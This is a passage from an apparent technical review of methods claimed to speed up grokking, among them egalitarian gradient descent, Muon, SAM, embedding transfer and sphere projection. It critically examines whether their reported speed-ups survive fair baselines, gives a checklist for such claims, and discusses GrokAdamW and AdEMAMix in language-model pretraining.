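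Prieto and colleagues found that rounding errors stop generalization, while Liu and colleagues link the same errors to its return. Both can be true, since the plots of stalled learning from Prieto and colleagues stop at 20,000 epochs, which may be too early to show a later recovery. Training without weight decay can depend on the number format and on details of Adam. For instance, the spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues raised a small constant in Adam's denominator from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵.

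### Equal speed in every direction

A layer's weights form a matrix, and so does their gradient G. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into simple parts:

$$G = s_1 u_1 v_1^\top + s_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots = USV^\top$$

Each part strengthens the layer's response u to an input pattern v, and its singular value s determines how fast this happens. If the singular values are 100 and 1, plain gradient descent changes the first response a hundred times as fast as the second. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* proposes setting all of them to 1:

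$$\tilde G = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}\,G = UV^\top$$

The paper argues that networks grok because the directions needed for generalization have small singular values. It illustrates this with a linear model that has a strong feature and a weak one. At a learning rate of 0.1, the error in a feature's weight halves in about 7 steps if the feature's variance is 1, but takes about 690 steps if the variance is 0.01. If the weak feature's weight starts out large and wrong, the model can fit its training set quickly and still fail on held-out examples for a long time.

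The paper proves that multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix removes this wait. The linear model has one output, so its gradient is a single row with one singular value. Egalitarian gradient descent, the method that the paper tests on networks, would set that value to 1, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. The proof therefore supports the general idea of equal speeds but does not cover egalitarian gradient descent.

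### The claimed link to gradient filtering

*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* also describes its method as a simplified version of Grokfast. For a column g of the gradient matrix, the egalitarian update is:

$$(GG^\top)^{-1/2} g = \frac{c_1}{s_1}u_1 + \frac{c_2}{s_2}u_2 + \dots \qquad c_j = g \cdot u_j$$

Dividing by s_j weakens the directions with large singular values. The paper calls these the "high-frequency" directions and concludes that its method has the same filtering effect as Grokfast.

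The link between egalitarian gradient descent and Grokfast is an analogy, because frequency in Grokfast means how quickly a gradient changes from step to step, while a singular value measures how strong a direction is within a single step. Suppose two directions stay constant during training, with strengths of 10 and 1. Grokfast with λ = 2 triples both, so one remains ten times as strong as the other, while egalitarian gradient descent makes them equal. If the two directions are instead equally strong but one flips its sign at every step, Grokfast triples the constant one and barely changes the other, while egalitarian gradient descent treats them alike. The methods would have similar effects if the strong directions were also the ones that change quickly, but the paper does not show that they are.

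### Egalitarian gradient descent in practice

The main experiments used a plain two-layer network, half of the table and ordinary gradient descent in batches. The results for addition modulo 97 were:

| Method | Epochs to 95% held-out accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 5,392 | 156.9 |
| Egalitarian, exact decomposition | 116 | 10.9 |
| Egalitarian, approximate decomposition | 139 | 11.5 |
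| Column normalization | 328 | 10.3 |

The exact method needed 46 times fewer epochs, but each epoch took about three times as long, so it was 14 times faster in wall-clock time. Column normalization divides each column of the gradient by its length. It does not equalize the singular values, yet it took slightly less time than the exact method.

This suggests that much of the gain may come from the length of the steps. Ordinary gradient descent takes tiny steps once a network has fitted its training set, while egalitarian gradient descent and column normalization take steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is. Running ordinary gradient descent with fixed-length steps would have shown how much of the gain comes from equalizing the directions.

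AdamW already compensates for small gradients, so comparisons with adaptive optimizers are more informative. The paper's experiments combined its method with Adam on a transformer and with AdamW on the MNIST task, using the code and settings of Lee and colleagues.

| | Multiplication modulo 97, steps to 95% | MNIST, steps to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Adam or AdamW alone | 55,780 | 43,100 |
| Grokfast | 910 | 1,800 |
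| Egalitarian, exact | 1,170 | 700 |
| Egalitarian, approximate | 980 | 500 |

On multiplication, Grokfast was slightly faster than both versions, and the exact version was extremely unstable. On MNIST, the egalitarian method was clearly faster than Grokfast. However, the 910 steps for Grokfast exactly match the Grokfast paper's result with weight decay, so the baselines probably had less weight decay than the filtered runs, as they did in that paper. The tables also don't show how much results varied between repeated runs.

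Only the exact version of the method has no extra settings to tune, although the paper promotes the method as a whole this way. The approximate version requires choosing how many directions to keep. On one sparse parity task, the network took 176 epochs to reach 95% accuracy with 30 directions and never reached it with 40. The paper also recommends switching the method off once held-out accuracy is high enough, so in practice the held-out set helps control training.

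The idea came from analyzing the gradients' singular values, with modular arithmetic as a test. The circuit analyses played no part in the design.

### Muon

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, performs nearly the same operation on an average of past gradients. For each weight matrix W, it updates a running sum M, the momentum, and orthogonalizes it:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t \qquad M_t = USV^\top \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,UV^\top$$

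Here μ sets how quickly old gradients fade and η is the learning rate. The momentum determines which directions appear in the update, and orthogonalization makes them equally strong.

Muon avoids an exact decomposition by using Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. In its simplest form, each round replaces X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. This leaves the directions unchanged and turns every singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

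Tveit and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on six small tasks: addition, multiplication, division, exponentiation and greatest common divisors modulo 97, and the parity of ten-bit numbers. They also varied the output function, using softmax, StableMax or sparsemax. Across all these conditions, held-out accuracy took an average of 153.09 epochs to reach 95% with AdamW and 102.89 with Muon, about a third fewer.

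This is fairly weak evidence. The paper gives the same weight-decay strength for both optimizers but does not report their learning rates, and a poorly chosen learning rate for AdamW could produce a difference of this size. It also gives only overall averages, so readers can't tell whether Muon was faster on every task or whether StableMax made a difference. The training set for addition and division was 80% of the table. Nanda and colleagues found no delay on addition with 60% or more, so the comparison may partly measure how quickly the networks learned overall rather than the length of the delay.

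The reported p-value is also too small. A t-statistic of 5.0175 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the paper gives 6.33 × 10⁻⁸. The difference would still be highly significant with the correct p-value, but a significance test cannot correct for an untuned baseline.

Tveit and colleagues suggest several reasons why Muon might help, including broader exploration and protection against softmax collapse, but they did not test these reasons separately. Wang's later ablation set out to do that. Tveit and colleagues chose their tasks because networks reliably grok on them, and they did not examine the circuits.

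Orthogonalized updates can keep a network learning while its training loss barely changes. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, updating the hidden weights with orthogonalized steps of fixed length and no momentum. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, training loss varied by less than 8% in every run, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

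Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also used Fourier analysis to measure how much of the hidden neurons' activity depended only on the sum a + b. This share rose from about 2% to 12% over the same period. A new readout fitted to the hidden features reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did, so the features were useful well before the network made good use of them. These results show that progress can continue with such updates at nearly constant loss, but not that it is faster than with AdamW, because the study did not compare the speed of different optimizers.

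### Better starting features

If the delay is the time a network needs to learn suitable features, giving it those features at the start should shorten the delay. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), by Zhiwei Xu and colleagues, proposes doing this by transferring a weaker model's embedding to the target network. In modular addition, a network stores its circles in the embedding, so even a partly trained embedding could provide a useful start. The method requires no knowledge of the circuit, because the weaker model learns the features in training.

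Any claimed speed-up should account for the computation used to train the weaker model. If that model trains for 8,000 steps and each step takes a quarter of the computation of a main-network step, its training uses as much computation as 2,000 main-network steps. The transfer then saves computation only if it shortens the main run by more than 2,000 steps. This extra computation matters less if several networks can reuse the same embedding.

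A new embedding can also shorten the delay even if it contains no useful features. Prieto and colleagues normally encoded each number with 113 inputs, one set to 1 and the rest to 0. When they replaced each code with a random 14-bit string, training and held-out accuracy rose together, without weight decay. They conclude that the shorter code makes the training set harder to memorize. A test of embedding transfer therefore needs a random embedding of the same size as a control, to separate the benefit of the learned features from the effect of making memorization harder.

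### Flatter solutions

Another common idea is that networks generalize better when their loss is flat, meaning that small changes to the weights barely increase it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for such solutions. At each step, it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and then applies the gradient from that point to the original weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(w_t + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert}\right)$$

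Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether this is enough to produce grokking. He adapted the setup of Nanda and colleagues, training one- or two-layer transformers on 30% of the input pairs for addition modulo 97 or 113. He chose this task because researchers already understood how networks learn to generalize on it, but he measured accuracy and flatness, not the circuits.

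When a one-layer network was trained on addition modulo 113, all five runs with weight decay alone generalized, after 5,538 epochs on average, while SAM alone failed in all five runs at every reported value of ρ. Across both moduli and both network sizes, all 180 runs with SAM alone failed to generalize. Their solutions were usually much flatter than those of the networks that generalized.

Harwani explains the failure with a small network whose memorizing and generalizing solutions he could write down by hand. The memorizing solution uses one neuron for each training example, while the generalizing solution uses one for each relevant pattern. With ten inputs, 100 training examples and two relevant inputs, his formulas give both solutions a total curvature of 12, but a squared weight norm of 9,200 for the memorizing solution and only 16 for the generalizing one. Favoring flatter solutions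 therefore doesn't help select the generalizing one, whereas weight decay strongly favors it. Varma and colleagues make a similar argument about efficiency.

However, the experiment does not fully rule out flatness as a cause. The runs with SAM alone used cross-entropy without weight decay, the conditions under which Prieto and colleagues found softmax collapse. Harwani reports no runs with StableMax or higher precision, so rounding errors may have stopped some networks from learning. Very confident networks also look flat, because the curvature of cross-entropy approaches zero as the loss does. Still, the result shows that SAM is not a substitute for weight decay in ordinary training.

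SAM did reduce the number of epochs when combined with weight decay. The table gives averages over the runs that generalized, using the best of the nine values of ρ for each network.

| Modulus and network | Weight decay alone | Weight decay and SAM | Reduction in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113, one layer | 5,538 | 1,639 | 3.4-fold |
| 97, one layer | 11,169 | 2,798 | 4.0-fold |
| 113, two layers | 11,266 | 5,616 | 2.0-fold |
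| 97, two layers | 6,770 | 4,255 | 1.6-fold |

SAM computes two gradients per step, so each epoch takes about twice as much computation. Measured in computation, the gain is at most about twofold for the one-layer networks. The two-layer networks gain nothing at modulus 113 and need more computation with SAM at modulus 97. Choosing the best ρ after seeing the results also makes these figures somewhat optimistic, especially since the weight-decay runs varied so much, with a standard deviation of 9,705 epochs for two layers at modulus 113.

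## How much of the reported speed-up survives a fair comparison?

A speed-up is the ratio of two step counts, and it can mislead in three ways. The baseline may be slow only because of its settings, the new method may reach the accuracy threshold without staying above it, and each of its steps may take more compute. The 50-fold figure for gradient filtering had the first problem because its baseline had no weight decay. When a programmer ran a baseline with weight decay, it generalized in about 2,000 steps.

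### How far ordinary settings move the baseline

In Truong and colleagues' formula, the delay before generalization is inversely proportional to weight decay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) finds the same scaling in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Cutting the baseline's weight decay to a tenth therefore makes its delay ten times as long, and the speed-up of any method compared with it looks ten times as large.

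Networks follow this rule over part of the range of weight decay. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, cutting the weight decay from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the time to generalize on addition from about 16,300 steps to 98,000, a sixfold increase for a fivefold cut. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 made much less difference.

Manir and Rupa varied the weight decay for two kinds of network on addition modulo 97, with three runs per setting.

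| Network | Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, four layers, gradient descent with momentum | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – |
| | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | Never fitted the training set |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | – |
| | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,667 |
| | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,333 |
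| | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,333 |
| | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

A method with no effect would appear almost six times faster than the transformer baseline if its runs used a weight decay of 0.5 and the baseline used 0.1.

The transformer's best weight decay, 5, probably came out ahead by luck. When Manir and Rupa ran that setting five times, the average delay was 50,800 steps, the same as the average of five runs at a weight decay of 1. They still treat 5 as the optimum. Their estimate of how much slower transformers are than plain networks also changed with the settings, from 2.18-fold in early runs to 1.11-fold and then 1.90-fold. The change from 1.11 to 1.90 came entirely from tuning the plain network.

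The activation function also affects generalization. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smoother function, cut the plain network's average delay from 196,800 steps to 45,600. But in a narrower network with more weight decay, the GELU version never generalized, while the ReLU version did in two of five runs.

Training settings also change how often a network generalizes at all. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports on a network with about 12,000 weights, trained on addition modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of runs generalized, compared with 27% at a weight decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1. An average over successful runs doesn't show these differences.

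Tuning each optimizer separately can remove the gap between them. In *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), AdamW's median time to generalize ranged from 8,100 steps to 650, depending on the learning rate and weight decay. At their fastest settings, plain gradient descent took 800 steps and Muon took 875. These results show no advantage for Muon, but they don't clearly favor AdamW either, because its fastest setting worked in only two of three runs.

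### Picking the best of many runs

Tuning a new method extensively and its baseline hardly at all also inflates the speed-up. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) added a penalty on variation in a network's hidden vectors outside a chosen number of main directions. With the penalty, a plain network learning addition modulo 97 generalized after 6,900 steps instead of 362,100, a 52-fold gain. Kazanskii tried 25 combinations of strength and schedule for the penalty, but ran the baseline with one learning rate and a weight decay of 0.1.

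For transformers, the gains were only 1.5- to 2-fold, and the smallest, on the permutation task, may not be real. Three of Kazanskii's sweeps on that task include the same settings (16 directions, a strength of 1 and a start at step 1,000), but their average times were 68,000, 48,900 and 93,600 steps. The summary uses 48,900, a 1.48-fold speed-up over the baseline's 72,600. The mean of all three is about 70,200, which is almost no gain. On addition, repeated settings gave similar times, so the twofold gain there is more credible, though it is still relative to a baseline with a weight decay of 0.1.

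### Which part of Muon helps

Tveit and colleagues attributed Muon's advantage to both orthogonalization and control of the size of the weight matrices. Wang tested orthogonalization separately from a scale factor that multiplies each update:

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\max\left(1,\ \frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}\right)}$$

A layer with 128 inputs and 512 outputs has a factor of 2, and a square matrix has a factor of 1. The factor works like a higher learning rate for layers with more outputs than inputs. It does not limit the size of the weights, so the experiment does not test the effect of limiting them.

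Wang trained a one-layer transformer on 40% of the addition table modulo 97, with five runs per variant and a learning rate of 0.001. AdamW updated the embedding and output weights in every variant. First crossing is the step at which held-out accuracy first reaches 95%. Stable grok is the step after which it stays at or above 95% for the rest of training.

| Variant | First crossing | Stable grok | Arithmetic operations |
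|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 | 2.96 × 10¹³ |
| Orthogonalization alone | 1,744 | 1,744 | 2.78 × 10¹³ |
| Scaling alone | 3,088 | 4,932 | 4.69 × 10¹³ |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 | 3.60 × 10¹³ |

Orthogonalization alone did as well as full Muon and crossed the threshold 1.36 times as fast as AdamW. Scaling alone was slower than AdamW on average, and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,107 steps. The speed-up therefore comes from orthogonalization, but it is small compared with the speed-ups claimed for other methods.

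The learning rate matters more than the choice between these optimizers. At a rate of 0.003, AdamW first crossed the threshold at step 838, in fewer than half the steps Muon needed at 0.001. Muon took 881 steps at 0.003, so it no longer crossed before AdamW.

### Crossing the threshold and staying there

Muon approximates orthogonalization with five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration. Wang also tried a single round, which takes less compute but leaves the singular values less equal. The next table shows averages over eight runs, with the time each variant took to reach its first crossing.

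| Variant | First crossing | Stable grok | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,388 | 4,932 | 40.2 |
| Full Muon | 1,750 | 1,750 | 33.3 |
| Orthogonalization alone, five rounds | 1,630 | 1,630 | 30.2 |
| Orthogonalization alone, one round | 1,395 | 3,800 | 24.3 |

The one-round variant crossed the accuracy threshold first, but on six of the eight seeds its accuracy then collapsed, in some cases to between 23% and 38%. It took more than twice as long as full Muon to reach stable grok. Before running the experiments, Wang had chosen first crossing as the main measure, which alone would have ranked the one-round variant best.

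The table also shows that slower steps reduce the speed-up. Full Muon needed 1.36 times fewer steps than AdamW but was only 1.21 times faster in seconds, because each step took about 13% longer. The programmer who questioned the 50-fold claim had first tried penalizing the singular values of the weights, which reduced the number of steps but made each one 258 times slower.

Stable grok also has a weakness, because it depends on how long training lasts. A longer run gives accuracy more chances to fall, so it can delay the stable-grok step but never make it earlier. This might explain an inconsistency in Wang's results. Muon's stable grok came at step 1,856 in the main experiment but at step 4,744 in a separate sweep at the same learning rate, although the first crossing was at step 1,856 in both. AdamW's stable grok came at step 6,044 in the sweep. Muon's lead in stable grok is therefore 2.4-fold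 in the main experiment and 1.3-fold in the sweep, and the paper does not explain the difference.

A network that looks stable may fail later. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes two networks that lost a substantial part of their test accuracy long after grokking. Weight decay reduced the drop in the plain network.

A short holding period can miss such collapses. In *Second-Order Muon Done Right*, Che (2026) tested Go-Muon, a version of Muon that also adjusts each update using statistics of the layer's inputs and gradients. Che dated grokking to the first of five consecutive evaluations, ten steps apart, with at least 99% held-out accuracy. On addition modulo 107, Go-Muon grokked at step 220 and Muon at step 4,520, a 20.5-fold difference. But Go-Muon's accuracy still fell below 99% at step 4,470, recovering at step 4,480. If both networks stayed at or above 99%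 after that, their stable-grok times were almost identical.

Che reports the relapse but does not count it against the speed-up. The comparison is also limited to one run per modulus and two learning rates per optimizer. Muon did better at 0.16, the lower of its two rates, but Che did not try it at 0.08, the rate used for Go-Muon.

### Other operations, other solutions

On multiplication, full Muon again crossed sooner than AdamW, at step 1,850 against 2,250. On subtraction it crossed later, at step 8,925 against 5,850, and one of its five runs never crossed. Wang attributes the slowdown to the scale factor and writes that both variants without it beat AdamW on subtraction. The reported numbers support that claim only for the fragile one-round variant. With five rounds, orthogonalization alone took 6,230 steps, slightly more than AdamW.

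All these results come from one author, one architecture and one scale. They are good evidence that orthogonalization matters more than scaling in this network, but weaker evidence that Muon generally beats a well-tuned AdamW on modular arithmetic.

The two optimizers also reached different solutions. At the first crossing, the largest singular value was 5.5 with full Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. AdamW's embedding concentrated on a few frequencies, like the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed, while Muon's used nearly all of them about equally. Wang's concentration score was 0.022 for Muon and 0.085 for AdamW. If the score is the usual sum of squared shares, Muon's embedding was close to the minimum of 0.021 for 48 equal frequencies, and AdamW's was about as concentrated as 12 equal frequencies.

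A random embedding would also have a flat spectrum, so Wang checked whether Muon had left the embedding as it started. With every optimizer, the distance between the starting and final embedding was about equal to the size of the starting one. This check is not conclusive, because the distance would have been the same if weight decay had shrunk the embedding almost to zero without changing its random directions.

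A flat spectrum doesn't rule out Fourier multiplication either, since the network that He and colleagues studied used all 11 of its frequencies. Removing frequencies from the logits, as Nanda and colleagues did, would be a better test than the embedding spectrum, which Wang calls a coarse proxy. Until someone runs that test, we won't know whether a network trained with Muon contains the circuit found in networks trained with AdamW.

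### Keeping the hidden vectors on a sphere

Some large gains persist in controlled comparisons, at least in shallow networks. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* examines Sphere+Fourier, a design based on work by Yıldırım (2026), in 960 runs. The design makes five changes at once: it rescales hidden vectors to length 1 after every update (projection), does the same to the output weights for each answer, multiplies the logits by 10, initializes the embedding with sine and cosine features, and removes weight decay.

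On addition modulo 113, a one-layer network with all five changes reached the threshold in all ten runs, after 720 epochs on average. The ordinary network reached it in only two of ten runs within 50,000 epochs. To see which changes mattered, the researchers tested all 16 combinations of projection, normalized output weights, larger logits and weight decay, with random starting embeddings. These are the average crossing times for the eight combinations with weight decay:

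| Other changes | Without projection | With projection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44,100 (2 of 10 runs) | 4,500 | 9.8 |
| Larger logits | 21,900 | 2,760 | 7.9 |
| Normalized output weights | 24,680 | 660 | 37.4 |
| Both | 9,420 | 820 | 11.5 |

None of the 20 projected runs crossed without weight decay or normalized output weights. Adding either one made projection work. With normalized output weights and no weight decay, 19 of 20 projected runs crossed. Networks trained without projection crossed only if they had weight decay.

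The baseline could again be improved. Normalizing the output weights and enlarging the logits made all ten unprojected runs succeed, as the last row shows. Fixing the ordinary network's attention to weight all inputs equally cut its average to 4,880 epochs, and Sphere+Fourier is less than seven times as fast.

Projection onto the sphere also changes the size of the vectors that enter the output layer, so the speed-up may come from that change rather than from the sphere itself. In networks with projection, normalized output weights and weight decay, raising the logit multiplier from 1 to 100 lengthened the average crossing time from 660 to 7,422 epochs. This fits the lazy-to-rich account, in which larger outputs lengthen the delay before generalization.

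A further test used five data splits, five seeds per split and no early stopping. With two layers, both designs crossed the accuracy threshold in all 25 runs. Sphere+Fourier took 1,608 epochs and the ordinary network took 18,368. Accuracy later fell back below the threshold in seven Sphere+Fourier runs and 22 ordinary runs, but 20 Sphere+Fourier runs and 23 ordinary runs finished above it. That difference of three runs is too small to show that either design maintains accuracy better.

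The advantage also disappears outside a narrow range of tasks and depths. Sphere+Fourier crossed in one of ten runs on subtraction modulo 113 and in none on addition modulo 59, though neither test had a matching baseline. With six layers, it was slower than the ordinary network. With ten or more, it never crossed, while the ordinary network did in at least nine of ten runs.

### A checklist for a claimed speed-up

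- Does the baseline have weight decay, and did its settings come from a search as wide as the new method's? *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) sets a good example. It compares a new regularizer with a control that has the same weight decay, then removes weight decay from both and compares them again, with a limit of 4,000,000 steps instead of 150,000.
- Is the baseline's best setting at the edge of the range searched? If so, a better one may lie outside it.
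- Was there a delay to shorten? With a large training set, the experiment may only measure ordinary learning speed.
- How many runs are there, and how much do they vary? Results from the runs used to choose the settings are too optimistic, so the final comparison needs new seeds.
- What happened to the runs that failed? An average should count them at the step limit, or the success rate should appear next to it.
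- Did accuracy stay above the threshold until the end, and how long was the run?
- How much time and memory does each step take, and how many trial runs did the tuning need?
- Does the gain appear with another operation, modulus and depth?
- If the claim is that the network learns the same algorithm sooner, did anyone examine the circuit?

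## What happened when these methods met language-model pretraining?

Of the main accelerators described so far, only Muon seems to have had careful, repeated tests in language-model pretraining. At 1.2 billion weights, it needed about 10% fewer training tokens than a well-tuned baseline. A brief literature search found no controlled pretraining test of gradient filtering, StableMax, the orthogonal-gradient optimizer or egalitarian gradient descent, though one may exist.

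Nobody knows whether these four methods help or hurt language-model pretraining, because none has had a controlled test. Such a test would train the same model on the same data with and without the method, tune both versions, and compare their held-out loss at the end.

### Four methods without a controlled test

Lee and colleagues ran only one text experiment with Grokfast, a film-review classifier. A tutorial on the Weights & Biases website includes what seems to be an informal trial on a "mini" GPT-2. The GrokAdamW software package also applies Grokfast's filter to language models, but without a baseline for comparison.

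Very large logits can make language-model training unstable. StableMax addresses this problem, but developers have mostly dealt with it in other ways. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), several recent models use z-loss, a penalty on the square of log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials in the softmax. Baichuan 2 instead penalizes the square of the largest logit. Both penalties keep the ordinary softmax, which StableMax replaces. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025), z-loss made little difference to the results. A fair pretraining test of StableMax would still need z-loss as one of its baselines, and the lower ImageNet accuracy with StableMax is a reason not to assume that it would do better.

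*Orthogonal Gradient Constraints Shape Noisy-Label Memorization Dynamics* (2026), a follow-up study of the orthogonal-gradient optimizer ⊥Grad, examines image classifiers trained with some wrong labels. With 500 training examples, a noticeable part of the gradient pointed along the weights, so removing that part changed the update. With 48,000 examples, the gradient was already nearly perpendicular to the weights, so there was little to remove. This is only a hint that ⊥Grad would probably change updates little in language-model pretraining, which uses far more data, because the experiments used small image networks.

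*OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) is about calibration, meaning how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. It includes a proof that a plain version of ⊥Grad settles at a point where any remaining gradient is parallel to the weights. The method can therefore stop even when larger weights would lower the loss. For example, if the weights are (3, 4) and the gradient is (−3, −4), ⊥Grad removes the whole gradient and the weights don't change.

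*Egalitarian Gradient Descent* tests its method on arithmetic and images. Muon, a closely related method, has been tested much more extensively, and its results are the best available evidence on how equal speeds affect a language model.

### GrokAdamW

Hartford, in *GrokAdamW*, released an optimizer that applies Grokfast's exponential filter and then AdamW. By default, the filter has the same settings as in the main experiment by Lee and colleagues, a memory constant of 0.98 and a strength of 2. GrokAdamW also changes the memory constant during training:

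$$\alpha_t = 0.98\,e^{-0.1\,S_t} \qquad S_t = \frac{L_{\text{val}} - L_{\text{train}}}{L_{\text{train}}}$$

Here S is the "grokking signal". Its formula comes from Hartford's usage example, and users can supply a different one. In single-pass pretraining, the training and validation losses are almost equal, so S is close to zero and the filter's memory stays at about 50 steps.

On a grokking task, the filter has almost no effect during the delay it is meant to shorten if it uses the same formula and the example signal. Suppose the training loss is 0.01 and the validation loss is 5, which is typical of the delay. Then S is 499 and the memory constant is practically zero, so the "average" is just the current gradient. The filter therefore multiplies every gradient by 3, and AdamW cancels this almost completely when it divides by the gradient's recent size.

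GrokAdamW also reduces AdamW's own momentum from layer to layer, so that it falls from the usual 0.9 to about 0.31 ten layers later. If GrokAdamW did beat AdamW on a language model, researchers would need further runs to tell whether the filter or the layer-by-layer momentum was responsible.

Hartford names one language model, Biggie-SmoLlm-0.15B-Base (about 0.15 billion weights), that was trained with the optimizer. He reports no loss or test score for it and no matching AdamW run.

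Another user, Syed-Hasan-8503, posted a second model of this size, *SmoLlm-0.15B-GrokAdamW*, on Hugging Face. The saved files show that the run used the training loop from Hugging Face's Transformers library. The optimizer's file is about three times the size of the model's (914 megabytes versus 304), which matches AdamW's two stored averages plus one for the filter. The upload has no model description and no comparison with another optimizer. These two models suggest that GrokAdamW can train a small language model without breaking down, but neither is evidence of a speed-up.

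### Grokfast and AdEMAMix side by side

AdEMAMix, a different optimizer with a slow gradient average, has done well in pretraining. Matteo Pagliardini, Pierre Ablin and David Grangier introduced it in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*. The table compares it with Grokfast, leaving out weight decay and minor corrections. Here g is the current gradient, s the slow average, m Adam's usual fast average and η the learning rate.

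| | Grokfast with Adam | AdEMAMix |
|---|---|---|
| New slow average s | 0.98s + 0.02g | 0.9999s + 0.0001g |
| Memory | About 50 steps | About 10,000 steps |
| Fast average m | Average of g + 2s | Average of g |
| Squared size v | Average of (g + 2s)² | Average of g² |
| Change to the weights | −ηm/√v | −η(m + 8s)/√v |

The strength of 8 is typical; Pagliardini and colleagues used 5, 8 or 10 depending on the model.

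Grokfast's slow average also enters Adam's divisor, but AdEMAMix computes the divisor from the raw gradient alone and adds its slow average afterwards. In the earlier example, with a steady gradient of 1 and noise of about 10, Grokfast raised the speed in the steady direction from 0.10 to 0.27 times the learning rate, and AdEMAMix would raise it to 0.90. Even without noise, where Grokfast makes no difference, AdEMAMix would move the weight nine times as fast as Adam.

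The two optimizers also amplify different gradients. Grokfast nearly triples a gradient that repeats every 1,000 steps, while AdEMAMix increases it by only about 1% because such a gradient mostly cancels out when averaged over 10,000 steps. AdEMAMix strongly amplifies only gradients that stay the same for much longer, and many grokking runs end before its slow average would reach full strength.

Pagliardini and colleagues cite Grokfast as related work, but their motivation was different. They wanted an optimizer that responds quickly to recent gradients and still uses very old ones. A single average cannot do both, because one with a short memory discards the old gradients and one with a long memory gives each recent gradient almost no weight. They rejected the nested averages that result from combining Grokfast with Adam, because nesting reduces the influence of recent gradients.

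They also ran the control missing from the Grokfast paper, AdamW with a longer gradient average. On language models with 110 million weights, they replaced the usual averaging constant of 0.9 with values from 0.99 to 0.99999, applied from the start, with a gradual increase, or from the middle of a run. None beat ordinary AdamW, so the gain comes from having two averages.

### What AdEMAMix gained

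In the largest experiment in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, a transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained with AdEMAMix on 101 billion tokens reached a similar loss to one trained with AdamW on 197 billion, 95% more. At 110 million weights, 256,000 steps with AdEMAMix were about as good as 500,000 with AdamW. The extra average added little training time. In the time AdEMAMix took for 256,000 steps, AdamW could have run only 2,379 more steps at the smaller size and 5,421 more at the larger one. AdEMAMix does require storing one more number per weight. Pagliardini and colleagues tuned both optimizers extensively, which makes this comparison much better than the one behind Grokfast's 50-fold figure.

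The AdEMAMix image experiments are closer to grokking because the networks trained on the same pictures many times. With 11 million images and 37 passes through the data, AdEMAMix easily beat AdamW. With a larger network, 1.3 million images and 320 passes, it lowered the training loss but not the test loss. The method therefore worked best when data was plentiful and repeated less.

Pagliardini and colleagues also inserted a single batch of text at a chosen point in training and measured the model's loss on it afterwards. With both optimizers, the loss dropped at once and then gradually rose as the model forgot the batch, but it rose more slowly with AdEMAMix. Lee and colleagues had linked slow gradients to generalization and fast ones to overfitting. That link does not hold in general, because here a very slow average of gradients helped a model retain particular training text.

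*How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization* (Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova, 2026) examined where AdEMAMix's advantage comes from. The researchers trained language models with 124 million weights using both optimizers at the same learning rate and weight decay. The weights grew about six times as large with AdEMAMix. Transformers rescale their hidden vectors, so only the direction of the weights matters for many weight matrices. A step of a given length changes that direction less when the matrix is larger. The larger weights therefore slowed learning, much as a falling learning rate would.

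Graldi and colleagues closed most of the gap by giving AdamW the same growth in weight size as the other optimizer. About a third of the gap remained when they held weight size fixed for both optimizers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a better-timed slowdown, which is quite different from the idea behind Grokfast.

In a test resembling ⊥Grad, they removed the part of AdEMAMix's update that points along the weights, and the weights grew less. Since that growth accounts for much of AdEMAMix's advantage, the same projection could be harmful in this setting. However, they applied it to the finished update, whereas ⊥Grad applies it to the gradient.

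AdEMAMix also did well in the later benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, who compared 11 optimizers on models with up to 720 million weights. They trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. At 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS reached the lowest final losses, clearly ahead of the rest. At 124 million weights, a version of Muon did best in the shortest small-batch runs, and AdEMAMix did best as training got longer. Pagliardini worked on both AdEMAMix and the benchmark, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. The benchmark did not include Grokfast, ⊥Grad or egalitarian gradient descent.

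### Muon came to grokking last

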